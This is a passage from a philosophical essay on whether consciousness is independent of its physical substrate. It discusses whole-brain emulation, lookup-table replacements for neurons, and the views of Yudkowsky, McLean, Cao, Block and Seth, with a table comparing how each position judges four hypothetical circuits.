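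Yudkowsky replied that he had called his standard sufficient, not necessary. Evidence that met it would satisfy him, but the standard does not establish how much detail experience depends on. He would also accept a coarser simulation if someone first built an extremely accurate one at the level of synaptic compartments and then proved the coarser version equivalent. Because a whole brain never does the same thing twice, researchers would have to check this on parts small enough to repeat their behaviour. They could then use the verified parts throughout the emulation.

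This answers the charge of arbitrariness but leaves "equivalent" undefined. If a coarser version only has to send the same signals across its boundary, a lookup table for a small group of neurons is equivalent by design. Engineers could then enlarge the table, proving equivalence each time, until it replaced the whole brain. Yudkowsky thinks that a whole-brain table would not be conscious, at least if it arose by chance, so he needs a stricter notion of equivalence. That notion must also require more than pairing off states, or Putnam's rock would count as equivalent too.

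A functionalist could look for a non-arbitrary grain in how the brain works. If neurons affected one another only through their firing, and nothing else influenced when they fired, that would be a good reason to describe the brain neuron by neuron and leave out the chemistry. Whether the brain has such a level is disputed.

### Does the brain have a software level?

Computers have such levels because engineers design them that way. An article in The New Atlantis describes a computer as a stack of layers, where each layer runs on the one below it but could run on a different one. A program doesn't depend on which processor runs it, and a processor design doesn't depend on whether the symbols are magnetic marks or colours on a paper tape. According to the article, plans for whole-brain emulation assume the mind fits this model.

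Euan McLean argues in *Is the mind a program?* (2024) that the brain probably has no such level. McLean says a computer on Earth could reproduce a person's experience by running a program only if some description of the brain met three conditions.

- It is simple enough for the computer to simulate at the brain's own speed.
- It is causally closed, which means that we can predict its later states from its earlier ones without knowing any finer details.
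- It contains enough information to determine what the person experiences.

A list of which neurons are firing might be simple enough, but McLean doubts that it is causally closed, because things not on the list also affect firing. One of these is ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. ATP helps waves of calcium spread through the brain's supporting cells, and these waves affect neural activity. Outside the cells, ATP breaks down into adenosine, which makes neurons less likely to fire and seems to be one of the main causes of sleepiness. A simulation that left out ATP might therefore predict the wrong firing. But a simulation that included it would also need to include whatever affects how ATP moves, and so on, until it was no longer simple.

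McLean also thinks there was no evolutionary reason for brains to separate software from hardware. Brains don't need to download programs written for other brains, and the separation uses extra energy. Computers whose hardware resembles the brain more closely can be 10,000 times as efficient as ordinary ones.

One objection from readers of the post was that no description of a real machine is perfectly closed, since a loose wire can change what a laptop does, but people still understand laptops by their software. Another reader suggested that leaving out ATP might only remove a source of error, because the brain has enough redundancy to do the same things without it. McLean conceded that any single candidate, such as ATP, was doubtful, but replied that with so many candidates, at least one probably matters. Another reader pointed out that a program could still have experience even if it can't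 reproduce exactly what a particular person experiences. An emulation might differ from the original no more than a person short of sleep differs from their rested self. McLean agreed that the post argues only against reproducing the *same* experience.

The brain may compute even if it has no separate software level. *The brain is a machine that runs an algorithm* gives the example of a mechanical adder. It makes no sense to ask which part of the adder is hardware and which is software, but the machine still runs the algorithm for binary addition. A table of sums gives the same answers without running that algorithm. So a functionalist who ties experience to the algorithm has a reason to doubt that a lookup table would support the same experience, even if the brain has no separate software level.

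In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth says part of the dispute could be helped by methods that measure how far a system's large-scale behaviour can be predicted or controlled without reference to smaller details. Properly functioning computers pass such tests by design, and he expects that living systems may not. But he also describes silicon chips that fail them. Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on evolution to configure chips for various tasks, and some of the resulting designs depended on how far certain components were from the power supply, while others depended on the temperature of the room. Function can therefore depend on material in silicon too, and this dependence seems to come from the way a system develops.

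### Could anything else do a neuron's job?

Chalmers asks us to suppose that a chip can do everything a neuron does for its neighbours. The philosopher Rosa Cao doubts that a simple substitute could. In Seth's account, Cao argues that mental functions depend on one another and on the body's chemistry in many ways, because evolution kept building new functions on old ones. Some of these dependencies may look like accidents, but other parts of the brain now rely on them, which severely limits what could replace a neuron.

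One of Cao's examples is nitric oxide, which neurons use as a signal. It passes through cell membranes and isn't confined to the junctions between cells, so a replacement would have to detect it at an impractically large number of places. Seth adds a finding by Chintaluri and Vogels that some neurons may fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of harmful chemicals. A chip wouldn't need that protection, but it would still have to send the same pulses at the same times because neighbouring neurons respond to them.

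In *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness*, McLean tries to design the chip and keeps having to add biological functions. It needs detectors for every neurotransmitter all over its surface, and a fast enough simulation of what each molecule would do inside the cell. It also has to release neurotransmitters, so it needs raw materials, which it would have to recycle from the molecules that arrive. At that point it would be easier to let the real chemical reactions happen than to simulate them, and McLean suspects that a designer might end up having to build a neuron.

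The same difficulty arises at the boundary of a lookup table. Suppose the circuit responds to nitric oxide at 100 places, with 16 distinguishable levels at each. That adds 400 bits to the table's input and multiplies the number of rows by 2^400, or about 10^120.

Cao's argument is about which devices could exist, and it doesn't refute the claim that consciousness is independent of its material. McLean quotes her remark that "Swiss cheese would make for a terrible bicycle chain, let alone a mind." Cheese fails because it is too weak to do what a chain does. A chain made from another material that was strong and flexible enough would work, and nobody would call it an imitation. *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* treats flexibility as a matter of degree, ranging from properties that only one substrate could support to properties that any substrate could support.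 If Cao is right, minds are close to the first extreme because few materials can perform the functions a mind needs.

Seth thinks we can learn little about the actual world by imagining a perfect silicon brain if there are good reasons to believe nobody could make one. That is fair if the question is what engineers will achieve, but the claim that consciousness is independent of its material, like Chalmers's principle, doesn't depend on anyone building such a brain.

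A lookup table built from neurons would have a similar problem, even though it is made of living cells. Only one cell in 10,000 would fire for each sum, so the circuit would use energy and release chemicals in a different pattern from the original. That would change its effect on the surrounding tissue unless the surgeon corrected for it.

### Mechanisms and living matter

Cao's argument allows for a perfect substitute that is conscious. Ned Block asks whether something could do the right job but lack experience because it did so by the wrong means. Block (2001), in *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness*, had already described the disagreement as one between functionalists, who identify consciousness with a role, and physicalists, who identify it with whatever fills that role. In the human brain, for instance, some biological process makes information available to many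 other processes. A functionalist would say that consciousness is that availability, and Block's physicalist would say it is the biological process.

*Does consciousness require biology?* (2025) describes Block's recent development of this idea. He suggests that consciousness may require particular biological mechanisms that underlie the brain's computations but are not themselves computations. One candidate is the brain's chemical signalling. Neurons use chemical synapses to inhibit one another, but Block acknowledges that electrical synapses can also do this. He also considers learning, which in living brains needs chemical synapses.

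In a January 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Block says that he cares about mechanisms, not the substrate. An abacus and an electronic calculator add by different mechanisms, and that difference might matter, but it makes no difference whether the abacus is wood or iron. If neurons could work in the same way with different ions, or even with silicon, he would expect no loss of experience. By this standard, he accepts that consciousness is independent of its material but rejects the idea that computational organisation is enough for it.

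Block takes the possibility seriously mainly because some processes survive a change of mechanism and others don't. A machine that carries out the computations involved in reasoning arguably does reason, but a machine can simulate freezing without anything turning to ice. Block says we don't know whether consciousness is more like reasoning or freezing. Although he says he has no strong evidence that consciousness requires biology, he considers this no less plausible than the computational view.

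The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau has objected that Block has not yet given the mechanism. *Does consciousness require biology?* makes the same objection and adds that anything that fills a role must consist of parts with smaller roles. A chemical synapse, for example, releases molecules that bind to receptors and change the next cell's readiness to fire. On this view, Block and the functionalists really disagree about how fine-grained the organisation has to be. That seems right, and it puts Block closer to Yudkowsky's critics than to anyone who thinks carbon is special, but it doesn't show that the coarser grain is enough.

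Seth defends biological naturalism more directly. He starts from the theory that perception is the brain's best guess about what causes its sensory signals. On this theory, the brain also makes guesses about the state of the body, mainly to keep the body alive. Experiences of emotion and of being a self may grow out of this regulation. The same self-maintenance continues inside each neuron, which, unlike a factory or a computer, constantly rebuilds its own parts and maintains its own boundary. Seth concludes that there may be no clear line between what living things do and what they are.

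Seth's position is more guarded than Block's description of him as someone who thinks that the stuff matters. Seth rejects the view that only carbon-based life can be conscious, and allows that other materials might support the same kind of self-maintaining activity. He also distinguishes a weaker version of his view, in which consciousness depends on functions that only certain materials can carry out, from a stronger version, in which it depends on the material itself. Only the stronger version clearly conflicts with the claim that consciousness is independent of its material.

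Kleiner objects in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. One such property is the entanglement of function with material, which Thompson's temperature-sensitive chips have even though they are not alive. If Kleiner is right, Seth may have found reasons to doubt that ordinary computers can be conscious without finding a reason to think that consciousness requires life.

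Even a strict biological view may not imply that a small table removes any experience. Saad, in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, distinguishes the "biological requirement" from looser connections between biology and consciousness. The requirement is roughly that nothing in our world has experiences unless it has biological states. A patient with a table in one patch of visual cortex still has many biological states, and so meets this requirement. To predict a loss, a biological theorist needs a more local requirement, that each part of an experience depends on living activity in the circuit that supports it.

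### How each side judges the four circuits

The verdicts below are inferences from these positions.

| Position | Chips that compute | Chips that look up | Neurons that look up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour is enough | Keep the experience | Keep it | Keep it |
| Chalmers, neuron by neuron | Keep it | No guarantee | Same as chips that look up |
| Yudkowsky | Keep it if every synaptic compartment matches | No assurance | No assurance |
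| Block | May lack the necessary mechanism | May lack the mechanism, and the steps have gone | Have the mechanism, but the steps have gone |
| Seth | Doubtful, because chips are not alive | Doubtful for the same reason | Alive, but differently organised |
| Cao | An exact substitute probably can't exist | The same problem | A similar problem |

They all agree that the original neurons support the experience. They disagree most about chips that compute, which is the case that tests whether consciousness is independent of its material. A lookup table adds nothing to that disagreement, because anyone who doubts that chips can support experience will doubt it whether the chips compute their outputs or look them up.

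The rewired neurons are the harder case for Block and Seth. Both describe conditions that consciousness might require, and these cells meet them because they are alive and signal chemically. But neither Block nor Seth claims that such conditions are enough. Seth doesn't think that all living things are conscious, and Block has long held that a machine that only retrieves stored replies has no intelligence. So they can say that the rewired circuit has lost some experience, but they would then be appealing to its organisation, as a functionalist would. On the theory Mogensen uses against Chalmers, experience is a pattern of activity in neural tissue. The rewired circuit still has the tissue, so here too only a change in the pattern could explain a loss.

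If the rewired neurons kept the experience and the lookup chips lost it, the claim that consciousness is independent of its material would be hard to defend, because the two circuits have the same connections. Block could still say that chips and neurons differ in mechanism as well as in material. But none of these writers argues that only the neurons would keep the experience, and the usual objection to lookup tables counts against that outcome.

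### Copying a brain and optimising the copy

The distinction between organisation and behaviour matters for whole-brain emulation. Engineers might copy the brain's structure closely, or they might look for the program that produces the same behaviour with the least computation, and the two approaches can fail in different ways.

Even in a close copy, the engineers might leave something out. Yudkowsky thinks an important omission would show because, for example, the emulation would stop talking about consciousness or have endless seizures. As in his argument about synapse-by-synapse copies, he considers it too unlikely that engineers honestly trying to copy the parts would hide such an omission by accident.

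His reasoning gives much less protection once engineers start to optimise, because they are then searching for a different mechanism with the same effects, and finding one would be no coincidence. Suppose they begin with an accurate simulation of every synaptic compartment in a patch of visual cortex. They replace it with a simpler model of each neuron, and later with one table for the whole patch. At each stage they compare the outputs with those of the previous version and correct any differences. These tests can catch a mistake in the table, but they can't detect a loss of experience that doesn't change the outputs. An optimised emulation produced this way might therefore claim to have mental images but have none.

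Even a simulation that closely copies the brain might not be conscious. Seth points out that nothing gets wet inside a computer that forecasts the weather, and that a brain simulation is sure to produce consciousness only if computation is enough for it. A computer might lack what he thinks matters whether it simulates neurons in detail or reads their outputs from a table. He thinks consciousness is more likely in hardware that is more like a brain or a living thing, so on his view faithful software on an ordinary computer is not enough. McLean fears a future full of simulations that people wrongly believe to be conscious. If computational functionalism is false, that could happen even without optimisation.

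A functionalist has less reason to worry about a close copy, but more reason to care about what happens to it afterwards. The participant who challenged Yudkowsky's choice of synapses predicted that engineers will simulate people as efficiently as they can unless computing resources stop mattering, especially since the emulations will say that they notice no difference. Yudkowsky's condition for using a coarser model is a proof that it is equivalent to the detailed one. That condition would restrain engineers only if they had first agreed on what the proof must preserve besides the outputs.
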